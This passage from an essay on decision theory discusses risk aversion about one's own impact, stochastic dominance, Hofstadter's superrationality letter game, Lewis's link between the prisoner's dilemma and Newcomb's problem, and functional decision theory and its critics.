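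Another proposal is an S-shaped function, such as the arctangent, which gives large gains and large losses less than proportional weight. Acting and doing nothing then tie in the tornado case, and remote chances of enormous harm no longer stop the agent from acting. But every comparison still involves the default, and large harms can count for too little. If u is the arctangent of the number of lives, the agent would accept a gamble with a 52% chance of saving ten people and a 48% chance of killing a hundred. She would also choose A in Swap and sweeten however large x became, because A scores 1.47 and B can never score more than about 0.79. Measuring lives in larger units would make these results less extreme, but then someone has to choose the unit.

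"Statewise sorting" deals with Swap and sweeten directly. St Jules lists each option's outcomes from worst to best, then compares the worst with the worst and the best with the best, instead of comparing the options state by state. For options with many possible outcomes, one compares them at each percentile. In Swap and sweeten, the sorted outcomes are 0 and 10 for doing nothing, 10 and 20 for A, and 10 and 20 + x for B. Compared with doing nothing, A now adds 10 and 10, while B adds 10 and 10 + x, so B is better for any positive x. In general, sorting rules out stochastically dominated options.

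St Jules grants that this gives up part of the idea's appeal, because the difference you make seems to be a difference within a state. On heads, B changes nothing, and sorting hides this. Sorting also makes your choice depend on the welfare of people you can't affect, since it influences which outcomes are worst and best. Leaving those people out would avoid this, but then you could again choose dominated options.

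Sorting doesn't help Rio and Renzo either. Suppose Rio knows that Renzo will choose Risky. If Rio does nothing, the total is 0 or 4. If Rio chooses Safe, it is 1.5 or 5.5, and if Rio chooses Risky, it is 4 for certain. After sorting, Safe adds 1.5 to both the worst total and the best, while Risky adds 4 to the worst and nothing to the best. With a square-root u, Safe again scores 1.22 and Risky scores 1, so Rio still chooses Safe.

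The remaining proposals change the default. They compare each option with a random choice among all the options, with the best or worst available, or with every other option in turn. St Jules accepts that such rules generally violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that whether A beats B shouldn't depend on whether C is available. Some also depend on how one counts options. Pressing a button with the left hand and pressing it with the right could count as one option or two, which would change how likely a random choice is to press it.

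Comparing every option with every other can even favour long shots. Suppose you can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. When the certain rescue is the default, the gamble usually falls short by one life. When the gamble is the default, the certain rescue has a tiny chance of falling short by 999,999. If u drops steeply for large losses, that tiny chance outweighs everything else and the gamble wins. This is a problem for anyone who became risk-averse about the difference they make in order to avoid such gambles.

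### Caution as a rule of thumb

A different defence accepts that the aim is to make the world as good as possible and treats difference-making risk aversion as a practical way of pursuing it. A donor can estimate how much good a vaccination programme will add, but she has little idea how much good the whole world will then contain. So it may be sensible to concentrate on acts that will probably help and avoid those that might do harm. Similarly, parents may do more good by looking after their own children than by trying to look after all children equally, because they know their own children's needs.

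This is a good reason to think about the difference one makes, but it doesn't justify being risk averse about it. A donor who maximises the average difference uses the same local knowledge and doesn't need to estimate the total either. Caution might still help people who tend to overrate long shots. Correcting their estimates would be better where possible, because general risk aversion also leads people to reject long shots they have assessed accurately.

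The rule of thumb would be safer if its users could tell when it leads them to a dominated option. In Swap and sweeten, B helps most when things would otherwise go badly, so one might hope the rule is safe whenever the background is independent of one's act. If the background also has a definite worst level, an option with a higher worst possible contribution can't be dominated, because its worst possible total is also higher.

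This protection can fail if the background has no definite worst level. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) shows that enough independent background risk can make the option with the higher average stochastically dominant. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) proves that for any bounded gamble with a positive average, some background risk makes accepting the gamble dominate refusing it.

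Suppose, for example, that Rio acts alone, and that the number of lives other causes will save is independent of Rio's project and has a standard deviation of about 14. It follows a double exponential distribution, which has a peak with an exponential tail on each side. For every possible total, Risky then has a better chance than Safe of reaching at least that total. The chance that the total is at least ten lives above the background average is 22.9% with Risky and 21.4% with Safe. The chance that it is no more than ten below is 84.6% with Risky and 84.2% with Safe. So Rio's cautious choice is dominated even without Renzo or a specially arranged coin toss.

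One could respond by rejecting stochastic dominance. In Rio's case, neither project dominates the other given any exact background level, and it may seem odd that uncertainty about something Rio can't affect should determine which project to choose. With enough background uncertainty, the principle can also require people to take long shots that many find fanatical. Someone who rejects it can still accept statewise dominance. But she must also either defend the doctor's choice of treatment A or find a weaker principle that rules out that choice without requiring the long shots.

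## Cooperation between people who reason alike

Rio and Renzo each chose the safe project because each took the other's choice as given. But they have the same options and the same attitude to risk, so each has good reason to expect the other to make the same choice. If Rio is certain of this, Rio only has to compare both choosing Safe, for a total of 3, with both choosing Risky, for a total of 4. Measured against both doing nothing, Safe scores √3 and Risky scores √4, so even a cautious Rio should choose Risky.

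This reasoning treats Rio's choice as settling Renzo's, although neither choice affects the other. Agents are correlated if their choices are evidence about one another but don't cause one another. Acausal reasoning considers what your choice implies about other agents' choices as well as what it causes. If such reasoning is sound, similar players can rationally cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma without a contract or any contact.

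### Settling an act without causing it

In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, Leslie imagines walking up to what looks like a huge mirror and touching your double's flesh instead of glass. The universe is deterministic and its two halves mirror each other exactly, so your double always does what you do. If you want a bird in the other half to die, you only have to throw a stone at the matching bird in yours. Your double throws the second stone, so you don't cause the second death, but you can ensure it.

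Leslie calls this "quasi-causation". Your double also quasi-causes your throw, and the relation can be imperfect. Suppose a computer model of you copies your choices 92% of the time, and you play a prisoner's dilemma against it for minutes of freedom. You each get a million minutes if neither confesses and a thousand if both do. If only one confesses, that player gets 1,001,000 and the other gets none. Under the evidential rule, staying silent has an expected value of 920,000 minutes and confessing 81,000. Leslie thinks it would be foolish to confess in the hope that this is one of the 8% of cases where the model doesn't copy you.

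On Leslie's account, your behaviour can quasi-cause similar behaviour in others, but not the underlying similarities that explain why you behave alike. Suppose a gene makes people smoke and also gives them a disease. Your smoking might quasi-cause your identical twin to smoke, but Leslie denies that it quasi-causes your twin to have the gene or the disease.

The clearest case is a dilemma between two copies of a computer program. Suppose you are a program that cares only about its own money. Someone copies you, runs the copy in a distant room and gives both of you exactly the same inputs. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000. Unless the hardware fails, you will both do exactly the same thing. You couldn't even draw a different picture from your copy if you were offered a large reward for it.

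Under causal decision theory, you should still keep the $1,000. Suppose you start out 99% sure that your copy will keep its own. The causal value of sending the money is then 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000, and the value of keeping it is $1,000 more, or $11,000. But you are certain to get $1,000,000 if you send the money and $1,000 if you keep it. The causal value of sending is so low because the calculation gives 99% of the weight to a case that can't occur, in which you send the money and your copy doesn't.

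Drescher (2009), in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, argues that a program can make choices even though its code and inputs already fix what it will do, because choosing is itself a computation. An agent works out what would happen if it took each action, and takes the one with the best result. It still carries out that computation when someone could have predicted the result, just as a person still adds up a column of numbers when the sum is predictable.

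Drescher then argues that we have a choice about some things we can't cause. If the universe is deterministic, the laws of physics applied to its state a billion years ago either imply that Drescher's right hand is up now or they don't. If Drescher wants that state to have been one that implies a raised hand, raising the hand is enough. Doing so doesn't change the past, but Drescher can't reasonably raise the hand without expecting the past state to have implied it. Drescher goes further than Leslie here, since the act settles a fact about the conditions that produced it.

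Drescher admits that these are appeals to intuition, and that a convincing case would need a theory of what "would be the case if" means. This gap is serious because on Lewis's reading of the phrase, which holds the past fixed up to the moment of choice, your choice would have made no difference to your copy's.

### Hofstadter's argument

In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to reply with one letter, C for cooperate or D for defect (Hofstadter 1985, *Metamagical Themas*). Each reply counted as a move against all nineteen other players. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected, and a lone defector would get $95. Hofstadter told the players to win as much money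 as they could for themselves, not to try to beat the others, and to consult nobody.

He hoped that they would reason like this:

1. Everyone faces the same game, and everyone knows it.
2. Everyone relies on reasoning alone, and knows that the others do too.
3. A valid argument is valid for everyone, so reasoning will lead all the players to the same letter.
4. So either everyone will play C or everyone will play D.
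5. I get $57 if everyone plays C and $19 if everyone plays D.
6. So I should play C.

Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason this way and count on the others to do the same. He denies that this involves any strange influence between minds. Two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. If one of them first gets 49 and then corrects the mistake, the other's answer doesn't change, but the first child should now expect that answer to be 39.

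Superrational players can end up acting differently. In another of Hofstadter's games, twenty people can each send a telegram to claim a billion dollars, but nobody gets anything if two or more send one. Nobody wins if all twenty make the same choice, so the best common policy is for each player to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if a chosen number comes up. There is then about a 38% chance that exactly one person sends a telegram, so each player wins with a probability of just under 2%. Randomizing doesn't help in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate with probability p, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 3p − p², which is highest when p is 1.

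The last step in the main argument is doubtful. Symmetry implies that rational players will all choose the same letter, but it doesn't determine which one. A causal decision theorist can agree that everyone will reach the same answer and insist that the answer is D. Hofstadter himself accepts that the players would still match if D were the rational choice. To get from matching to cooperation, you have to use the comparison between $57 and $19 to work out what reason requires, which means treating the shared answer as still open. In arithmetic, a child can't conclude that 507 divided by 13 is 49 because it would be nice if everyone got 49. But the analogy is imperfect, because the players are trying to work out which choice is best for them.

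### The twenty replies

Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. The average was $34.60, below the $57 each would have got if everyone had cooperated. Yet given what the others did, each defector would have got $25 less by cooperating, and each cooperator would have got $24 more by defecting.

Hardly anyone used the superrational argument. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate and lost sleep over it, but defected because he thought nothing he did would affect the others. Among the cooperators, Dan Dennett said he would feel better about $3 earned by cooperating than $10 earned by defecting, Charles Brenner didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Scott Buresh came closest to what Hofstadter wanted. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was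 typical, and correctly predicted that six or seven people would cooperate. But he then treated that number as fixed and defected.

The replies of one writer's twenty friends can't tell us much about people in general, but they show how much the argument depends on who else accepts it. Among the 19 other players, each cooperator had 5 fellow cooperators and each defector had 6 cooperators, a difference that arises only because players don't play against themselves. So in this group, playing C was no sign that others would play C. Hofstadter later wished he had stressed in the letter that all the players were highly rational, which might have linked their choices more closely.

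Similarity can also spread distrust. In a game that Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented, twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back has a higher expected payoff than pushing only if there is more than a 10% chance that all nineteen others hold back too. If their choices are independent and equally likely, each of them must be at least 89% likely to do so. A player who wavers slightly and thinks she is typical will infer that everyone is wavering, which gives her a reason to waver more. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt", and thinks clever players may fall into it faster than slow ones.

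### Lewis's proof and the threshold

Hofstadter's argument requires players who are certain to reason alike. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, showed that the conflict between evidential and causal reasoning arises with much less similarity. In his version of the dilemma, each player may take a transparent box that holds $1,000 or leave it. Each also gets $1,000,000 if, and only if, the other player leaves the $1,000. The payoffs are these, with yours first:

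| | The other leaves the $1,000 | The other takes it |
|---|---|---|
| You leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
| You take it | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

Leaving the $1,000 is cooperating and taking it is defecting. You can have the $1,000 for certain, and you may also get $1,000,000, but nothing you do affects whether you get the million. The same is true in Newcomb's problem. The only difference is that there you get the million if a predictor expected you to leave the thousand, and here you get it if the other player leaves theirs.

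Lewis closes this gap in stages. The prediction doesn't have to come before your choice, as long as your choice can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on a process whose result could be used to make one. The ideal process would be to put a replica of you in the same position and see what it does. Even an imperfect replica can give some indication of what you will do, and the most easily available one is another person facing the same choice. Each prisoner is therefore a kind of predictor of the other, so the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side.

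How good must the replica be? Let a be your probability that the other player leaves the money given that you leave yours, and let b be your probability that the other takes it given that you take yours. On the evidential rule, the two acts are worth:

Leaving: 1,000,000a

Taking: 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − b)

Leaving is better if a + b is greater than 1.001, that is, if their average is greater than 0.5005. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* reaches the same figure by assuming that the two probabilities are equal. In general, the average must exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the smaller prize divided by the value of the larger one.

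In other words, the other player must be more likely to leave the money if you leave it than if you take it, by more than a tenth of a percentage point. If the other player has a 60% chance of leaving it when you do and a 59% chance when you don't, leaving is worth $600,000 and taking is worth $591,000.

This result depends heavily on the payoffs. Drescher's version pays $99 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual defection, and $100 to a lone defector, so the threshold is about 0.505. With the payoffs in Hofstadter's letter, suppose each opponent has probability c of making the same choice as you, whether you cooperate or defect. Your expected payoff per opponent is 3c if you cooperate and c + 5(1 − c) if you defect, so cooperation wins only if c is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Friends who think somewhat alike might easily satisfy Lewis's condition but fall well short of the 0.71 that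 Hofstadter's payoffs require.

Lewis allows that some pairs of players may be too different, or too random in their choices, to reach even the low threshold. For them, taking the money is rational on every theory. A low threshold also means that a small error in estimating the correlation can change the verdict. Few people could tell a correlation of a tenth of a percentage point from no correlation, or from a slight tendency for two players to choose differently.

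The proof also shows why correlated agents complicate the idea of a decisive situation. On the causal view, your choice never decides whether you get the million, because you get it only if the other player leaves the money, and always if they do. Your choice decides only whether you get an extra $1,000. On the evidential view, if you are sure that the two choices will match, you should treat the million as depending on your choice.

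### The case for defecting

Lewis did not think his proof was a reason to cooperate. He held that you should take the $1,000 no matter how alike the players are or how certain they are that they will choose alike. Your choice doesn't affect whether the other player takes their money, and in either case you end up $1,000 better off by taking yours.

This argument needs more than a table in which one row beats the other. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells describe an extortionist who asks a driver for $10 and will smash her windscreen if she refuses. Whether the windscreen ends up intact or broken, she is $10 better off if she hasn't paid. But she should obviously pay, because paying keeps it intact. Leslie makes a similar point about an actor who tries to imitate you in a prisoner's dilemma. You could conclude from the usual table that you should confess, but the actor would then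 probably confess too.

Causal decision theorists accept both examples. They say the table is a safe guide only when your act doesn't influence which column is real. Your act influences the extortionist and the actor, but not a prisoner in another cell. Leslie replies that quasi-causation can guarantee a result just as well as causation can, so it should undermine the table in the same way. The two sides therefore disagree about what you may hold fixed when you ask what would happen if you acted differently.

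### If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?

Evidentialists think it is decisive that pairs of similar players who cooperate do far better than pairs who defect, just as one-boxers do far better than two-boxers. In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, Ahmed and Price (2011) emphasize that you can know before you act that the evidential choice tends to bring the better return.

This test compares people playing against different partners. Within a single game, a defector never ends up with less than the other player. Hofstadter's defectors earned almost three times as much as his cooperators because everyone was playing against the same mixed group. The cooperators would have earned more with more cooperative partners, but cooperating could not have earned them more with the partners they had.

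Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answers that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to be millionaires. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, because the predictor had set the riches aside for people who would choose irrationally. Spencer and Wells describe one-boxers as more fortunate, since they almost always choose in a room that contains more than $1,000,000, while two-boxers almost always choose in a room that contains $1,000. One-boxers therefore usually end up with more money even though, on this view, they choose badly.

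Spencer and Wells also give a case in which wealth *is* a sign of a better choice. You can press a white button or a black one, and you get what is in its box. A predictor has put $100 in the box whose button she expects you not to press, and nothing in the other. You get an extra $5 for using your right hand, but she predicts right-handed presses with 90% accuracy and left-handed ones with only 50%. Wherever the money is, pressing a given button with your right hand gets you $5 more than pressing it with your left. Yet people who use their right hand average 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15, while people who use their left average 0.5 × $100 = $50.

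Spencer and Wells think you should use your left hand, so they reject the principle that you should never choose an act that does worse than another in every state beyond your control. But they still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. One difference is that everyone in the button case has the same $105 available, so people who use their left hand end up richer because they choose better. Another is that if you decide to press white with your right hand, you should then expect the money to be behind black, which gives you a reason to switch. If you decide to take both boxes, you still know that they hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Spencer and Wells hold that you should choose the act with the best actual result when you can know which act that is and would still know it after deciding.

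A defector in Lewis's dilemma meets this standard. She knows that taking the money gets her $1,000 more than leaving it would, and she still believes this after deciding to take it. This is a stronger argument for defecting than the appeal to the table, because it explains why the table is a good guide here and a bad one in the button case. But it still relies on holding the other player's choice fixed to work out the "actual result" of an act she doesn't perform, and an evidentialist will say that this is the point in dispute.

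*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (Ahmed 2019) challenges the claim that two-boxers lacked the opportunity to get rich. The argument borrows from Harry Frankfurt's work on free will. In one version of Frankfurt's cases, a surgeon, Black, has put a chip in Jones's brain. Jones can't decide to vote for McCain unless his brain first shows a certain pattern. If the chip detects the pattern, Black will step in and make Jones vote for Obama. The pattern never appears, and Jones votes for Obama without interference. Many philosophers would say Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain, because Black was ready to prevent it.

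Ahmed turns this into a Newcomb problem. Jones now chooses between button O, which pays $1,000, and button M, which pays nothing. He can't decide to press M unless the pattern appears first, and if it does, Black reprograms the machine so that either button also pays $1,000,000. Pressing O always adds $1,000, so causal decision theory recommends it. Jones presses O, the pattern has not appeared, and he gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones still had an opportunity to get the million, because nobody was stopping him from pressing M and Black had made sure that he couldn't press M without getting the million.

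The conclusion depends on the claim that Black's readiness to intervene removes an opportunity in the voting case, which a causal decision theorist could deny. She could also say that Jones had no opportunity to press M, since his brain never showed the pattern he needed. Ahmed points out that the missing pattern rules out choosing M only for the next few seconds, and Jones could still have chosen it later. Despite these objections, the argument makes it harder to treat it as obvious that two-boxers "never had the chance".

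Wells has argued that the taunt can also be turned against evidentialists, because in one problem causalists get richer than evidentialists although both have the same opportunities to make money. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* replies that Wells's central example could describe any of four different problems, and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in every one.

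Lewis thought the dispute was a standoff. He tried to show that getting rich doesn't prove a choice rational by finding a case in which a predictor rewards people for violating the *evidential* rule. No such case is possible if the players know how the rewards work. Once a reliable predictor announces that she will reward a certain choice with a million dollars, that choice becomes the best news, so the evidential rule recommends it. Evidentialists can therefore consistently treat expected riches as a mark of rationality, and causalists can consistently refuse to. *Richness and rationality* also concludes that the argument from wealth doesn't settle whether causal decision theory is right.

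The two sides agree about what to hope for. A causal decision theorist playing against her twin should hope that her twin cooperates, since she will then choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 instead of between nothing and $1,000. She may even be glad to learn that she is the cooperating type. She denies only that this is a reason to cooperate. The complaint that someone has rigged the game is less convincing here than in Newcomb's problem, because no outsider is rewarding irrationality. She faces the smaller payoffs because her twin, who reasons exactly as she does, defects.

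### Acts that influence nothing

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that evidential decision theory can't make sense of cases where the best act has no influence on the outcome you want, because the theory implies that an act you believe to have no influence is never the best one. This objection doesn't involve predictors or twins.

Arithmetic explains why. In purely evidential terms, an act A has no bearing on an outcome E if it leaves the probability of E where it was:

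P(E | A) = P(E)

But P(E) is an average of the probabilities of E given each available act, weighted by how likely you are to perform each one. If A is exactly average, either all the acts tie or at least one of them is better than A.

In the medicine delivery, suppose the nurse has a 90% chance of getting through if you stay at home. If you drive, you may block the narrow road, and the patient's chance of getting a dose falls to 70%. Staying is better for the patient, and the natural explanation is that it leaves the nurse alone. Now suppose you think you are equally likely to drive or stay. The patient's overall chance is then 80%, so staying raises it to 90%. The evidential rule correctly favors staying, but only by counting it as good news about the delivery, not as an act that makes no difference to it.

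Vassend thinks a full theory of rational action should give the right reasons for its verdicts, though an evidentialist could be satisfied with correct verdicts alone. Evidentialists can often imitate causal reasoning by holding other facts fixed. In the smoking gene case, if they hold fixed whether you have the gene, or a craving that reveals it, smoking is no further evidence of disease. Vassend argues that this method fails in the new cases. One could instead say that the theory starts from your probabilities, however you arrived at them, but Vassend thinks this would remove the difference between the two theories.

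The objection counts against defining "making a difference" as raising the probability of an outcome. By that definition, staying out of the nurse's way makes a positive difference, and the size of the difference depends on how likely you were to get in her way. The objection doesn't change evidential decision theory's verdict on the twin case.

### When you know what the other has done

Correlation matters to an evidentialist only while the other player's choice is uncertain. If you learn that the other player has left the $1,000, you get $1,000,000 by leaving yours or $1,001,000 by taking it. If you learn that they have taken it, you get nothing by leaving yours or $1,000 by taking it. In both cases your choice is no further evidence about theirs, so you should defect under the evidential rule as well as the causal one.

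Many people behave roughly like this. In Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992), students played a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. They cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. If they had worked out what they would do in each case and acted on that, they would have cooperated at most 16% of the time when they didn't know. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people sometimes act as if their choice could influence the other player's, without really believing that it can. The students may also have simply failed to think through the two possibilities, so the result is only weak evidence that they were following the evidential rule.

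Hofstadter thinks you should cooperate even if the other players' answers are already on your desk in sealed envelopes, and an evidentialist who trusts the correlation can agree. Both would disagree with Drescher about what to do once the envelopes are open. Drescher thinks it can make sense to cooperate even when you already know that someone has cooperated with you, because if you were the kind of person who defects at that point, people who reason as you do would not have cooperated.

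## Functional decision theory: choosing what a procedure outputs

Drescher's advice to cooperate with someone who has already cooperated needs a rule other than the causal and evidential ones, which both recommend defecting at that point. Functional decision theory (FDT) offers one. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. Under FDT, an agent should choose the output that has the best results wherever that function is computed, in the agent's own head or anywhere else.

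The case of the psychological twins illustrates functional decision theory (FDT). A player who follows FDT recognizes that she and her twin are going through the same reasoning, so they will make the same choice. She prefers that they both cooperate rather than both defect, so she chooses to cooperate.

### From superrationality to a formal theory

Hofstadter's superrational players also treated their shared answer as still open, but he had no formal account of why this was justified. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) presented a theory of that name as a formalisation of superrationality. The theory adds the results of computations to causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. If two people carry out the same computation, arrows run from its result to each of their acts. While one of them is still deciding, she is therefore uncertain about one result rather than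 two separate acts, and her decision settles that result for both people.

Yudkowsky also took up Nozick's 1969 question of why one-boxers should treat Newcomb's problem differently from cases like the smoking gene. In Yudkowsky's version, a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum lowers the risk of death in both groups, but gum-chewers die far more often than other people because most of them have the gene.

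Yudkowsky answers by asking what a causal decision theorist would bind herself to do in advance. She would commit to taking one box before the predictor examines her, because the commitment would cause the predictor to put in the million. She would have no reason to commit to avoiding gum, because that would not change her genes and she would lose the gum's protection. This is a real difference between the two cases, but causal decision theorists can accept it and still recommend taking both boxes once the money is in place.

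FDT developed from this work, and Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, defended it in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

### Subjunctive dependence

FDT relies on a kind of dependence that is wider than causation and narrower than correlation, which Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function.

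The standard example in functional decision theory works like Hofstadter's two schoolchildren. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6,288 and 1,048, will both display 7,336. They don't even need a common origin, since humans and aliens could have discovered arithmetic separately.

Causal dependence is a special case. A scribe who copies a calculator's answer would have written something else if the calculator had displayed something else. But coincidence doesn't count as dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would have made no difference to the colour of the one in Tokyo.

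### The rule and the twins

Yudkowsky and Soares write all three theories in the same form. Each tells you to choose the option a with the highest expected value, but they calculate that value differently:

EDT: E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x)

CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, P is her set of probabilities, and G is a diagram of what depends on what. The "do" operation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it in the diagram, and leaves everything else unchanged. In CDT that variable is the agent's physical act, while in FDT it is the output of her decision procedure when it runs on P, G and x. FDT's diagram has an arrow from that output to every place where the procedure operates.

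For the twins, with the payoffs from Lewis's version of the dilemma, the calculation goes like this:

1. Set the output to "cooperate". Your act becomes "cooperate", and so does your twin's. You get $1,000,000.
2. Set the output to "defect". Both acts become "defect". You get $1,000.
3. The first result is better, so the procedure outputs "cooperate".

CDT changes only your own act and leaves your twin's where it was, so defecting comes out $1,000 ahead.

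The same method works if you aren't sure that the other player is your twin. Let s be the probability that the other player runs your procedure. Otherwise, suppose they cooperate with probability k for reasons unconnected with yours. The two outputs are then worth:

Cooperate: 1,000,000 × [s + (1 − s)k]

Defect: 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − s)k

Cooperating is better if s is above 0.001, which is Lewis's threshold in another form. With the payoffs in Hofstadter's letter and k at one half, the threshold is 3/7, or about 0.43. EDT gives the same verdicts here because the shared procedure is the only source of correlation between the players.

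### Decisive in two places at once

On the causal view, your twin's choice has already made your getting the million either guaranteed or hopeless. Under FDT the situation is decisive, because you get the million if and only if the procedure you share outputs "cooperate". Your twin's million depends on the same output, so one choice is decisive for both of you. If Hofstadter's twenty friends had all used the same procedure, its output would have determined all twenty letters.

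This resembles the argument for wanting the outcome to depend on you, but that argument ranks situations by whether the good outcome depends on the agent's act, while FDT ranks the options within a situation. FDT also changes what counts as depending on the agent's choice, but it gives no reason to value dependence for its own sake, since V measures only how good the outcome is. An FDT agent who meets a machine that always cooperates should defect and collect $1,001,000, which is more than she could get with her twin.

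Dependence can even be disastrous for an agent. In the story philosophers call "Death in Damascus", Death tells an agent that he is coming for her tomorrow, and he predicts perfectly where she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and surviving would be worth $1,000,000 to her. An FDT agent recognises that Death's destination depends on her decision, so she will die either way, and she stays to save the $1,000. She would be much better off if Death chose a city at random, independently of her decision.

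Causal decision theorists find this case harder. If you expect to stay, you should expect Death in Damascus, so Aleppo looks safer, but once you expect to flee, Damascus looks safer. One proposed solution is to settle into a state where you are 50.05% likely to stay and the two options look equally good. Yudkowsky and Soares then offer you, for $1, a coin that Death can't predict, which would give you a real 50% chance of survival. They argue that a causal decision theorist would refuse it, because she evaluates each city as if she already had about that chance, even though she knows Death will find her.

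### Why correlation isn't enough

EDT and FDT come apart when an act is evidence about something that doesn't depend on the agent's procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares show this with a case they call "XOR blackmail". You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A predictor who is always honest and always right finds out whether the rumour is true and works out how you would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. She sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

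- there are no termites, and you will pay
- there are termites, and you won't pay

You have just received the letter, which explains all this, so you can be certain that there are no termites if you pay and that there are termites if you refuse. EDT therefore recommends paying, since losing $1,000 is much better news than losing $1,000,000.

FDT recommends refusing. The predictor has a model of your procedure, so the procedure's output affects whether the letter comes. It doesn't affect whether you have termites, so the diagram has no arrow from your procedure to them. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. People who would pay lose an average of 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $10,990, while people who would refuse lose an average of $10,000. Those who would pay are just as likely to have termites, and they get the letter only when their houses are sound.

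An evidentialist can correctly answer that among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose far less than those who refuse. This is the same kind of comparison that favours one-boxers, but it is misleading here because a person's willingness to pay helps determine whether she receives the letter. Before hearing the rumour, even someone who follows EDT would want to commit to refusing.

CDT also recommends refusing, so this case alone doesn't favour FDT over CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT avoids EDT's mistake here without giving up cooperation between twins.

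### Supposing that the procedure gave another answer

If your procedure outputs "cooperate" on certain inputs, it does so as a matter of logic. To work out what would happen if it output "defect", you have to suppose something impossible, like 6,288 plus 1,048 not being 7,336. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossible and have no accepted theory of how to evaluate them. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Their formula takes the diagram G as given. Pearl explained how to infer a causal diagram from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence.

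Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why this is serious. When mathematicians suppose a falsehood in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. An agent making this supposition also presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false, so her degrees of belief break the laws of probability. It is also unclear whether she should hold fixed what FDT recommends in other problems. If she shouldn't, she might have to choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

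Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people reason quite well about impossible things. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although it may be a necessary truth. And an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor would have responded to a different output. This is a good reply for an agent who hasn't yet worked out what her procedure will output, since both answers are still open to her. It is less convincing for the agent in their examples, who is almost certain that she will take one box and must still work out what would have happened if she hadn't.

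Schwarz wonders why the supposition has to be impossible. You could instead suppose that you are the kind of agent who cooperates in this situation, which is an ordinary fact that might have been otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar idea, in which you imagine using a different procedure, but they object that you would still have to imagine every predictor making a different prediction to match. So this approach removes the impossibility, but you still have to say what else would change. That is easy for copies of a program and much harder for two people who merely think alike.

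### When two agents run the same procedure

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) argues that there is often no fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. Suppose a foreign calculator is just like yours, except that it displays a minus sign exactly when yours doesn't. It may work out the sum and then reverse the sign, or people there may use the minus sign to mean "positive", in which case it does exactly what yours does. Which description is right depends on how one interprets the display. MacAskill thinks that whether a predictor's model of you runs the same procedure as you also depends on interpretation.

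One could insist on the most natural interpretation, but MacAskill replies that on almost all accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might match your procedure, and you would then have to imagine the economy changing along with your choice. Abram Demski, who works on related theories, answered that this indeterminacy is a problem for other decision theories too. That may be right, but it affects FDT more, because FDT's verdict in the twin case depends on whether the procedures are the same.

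A predictor may also succeed without running anything like your procedure. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes in detail how someone could build a moderately accurate predictor today by sorting people into categories and recording what others in each category chose. Such a predictor can be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box, but FDT would seem to treat the link between choice and prediction as mere correlation and recommend taking two. Demski suggested that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill thinks FDT would then lose much of its appeal, since the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

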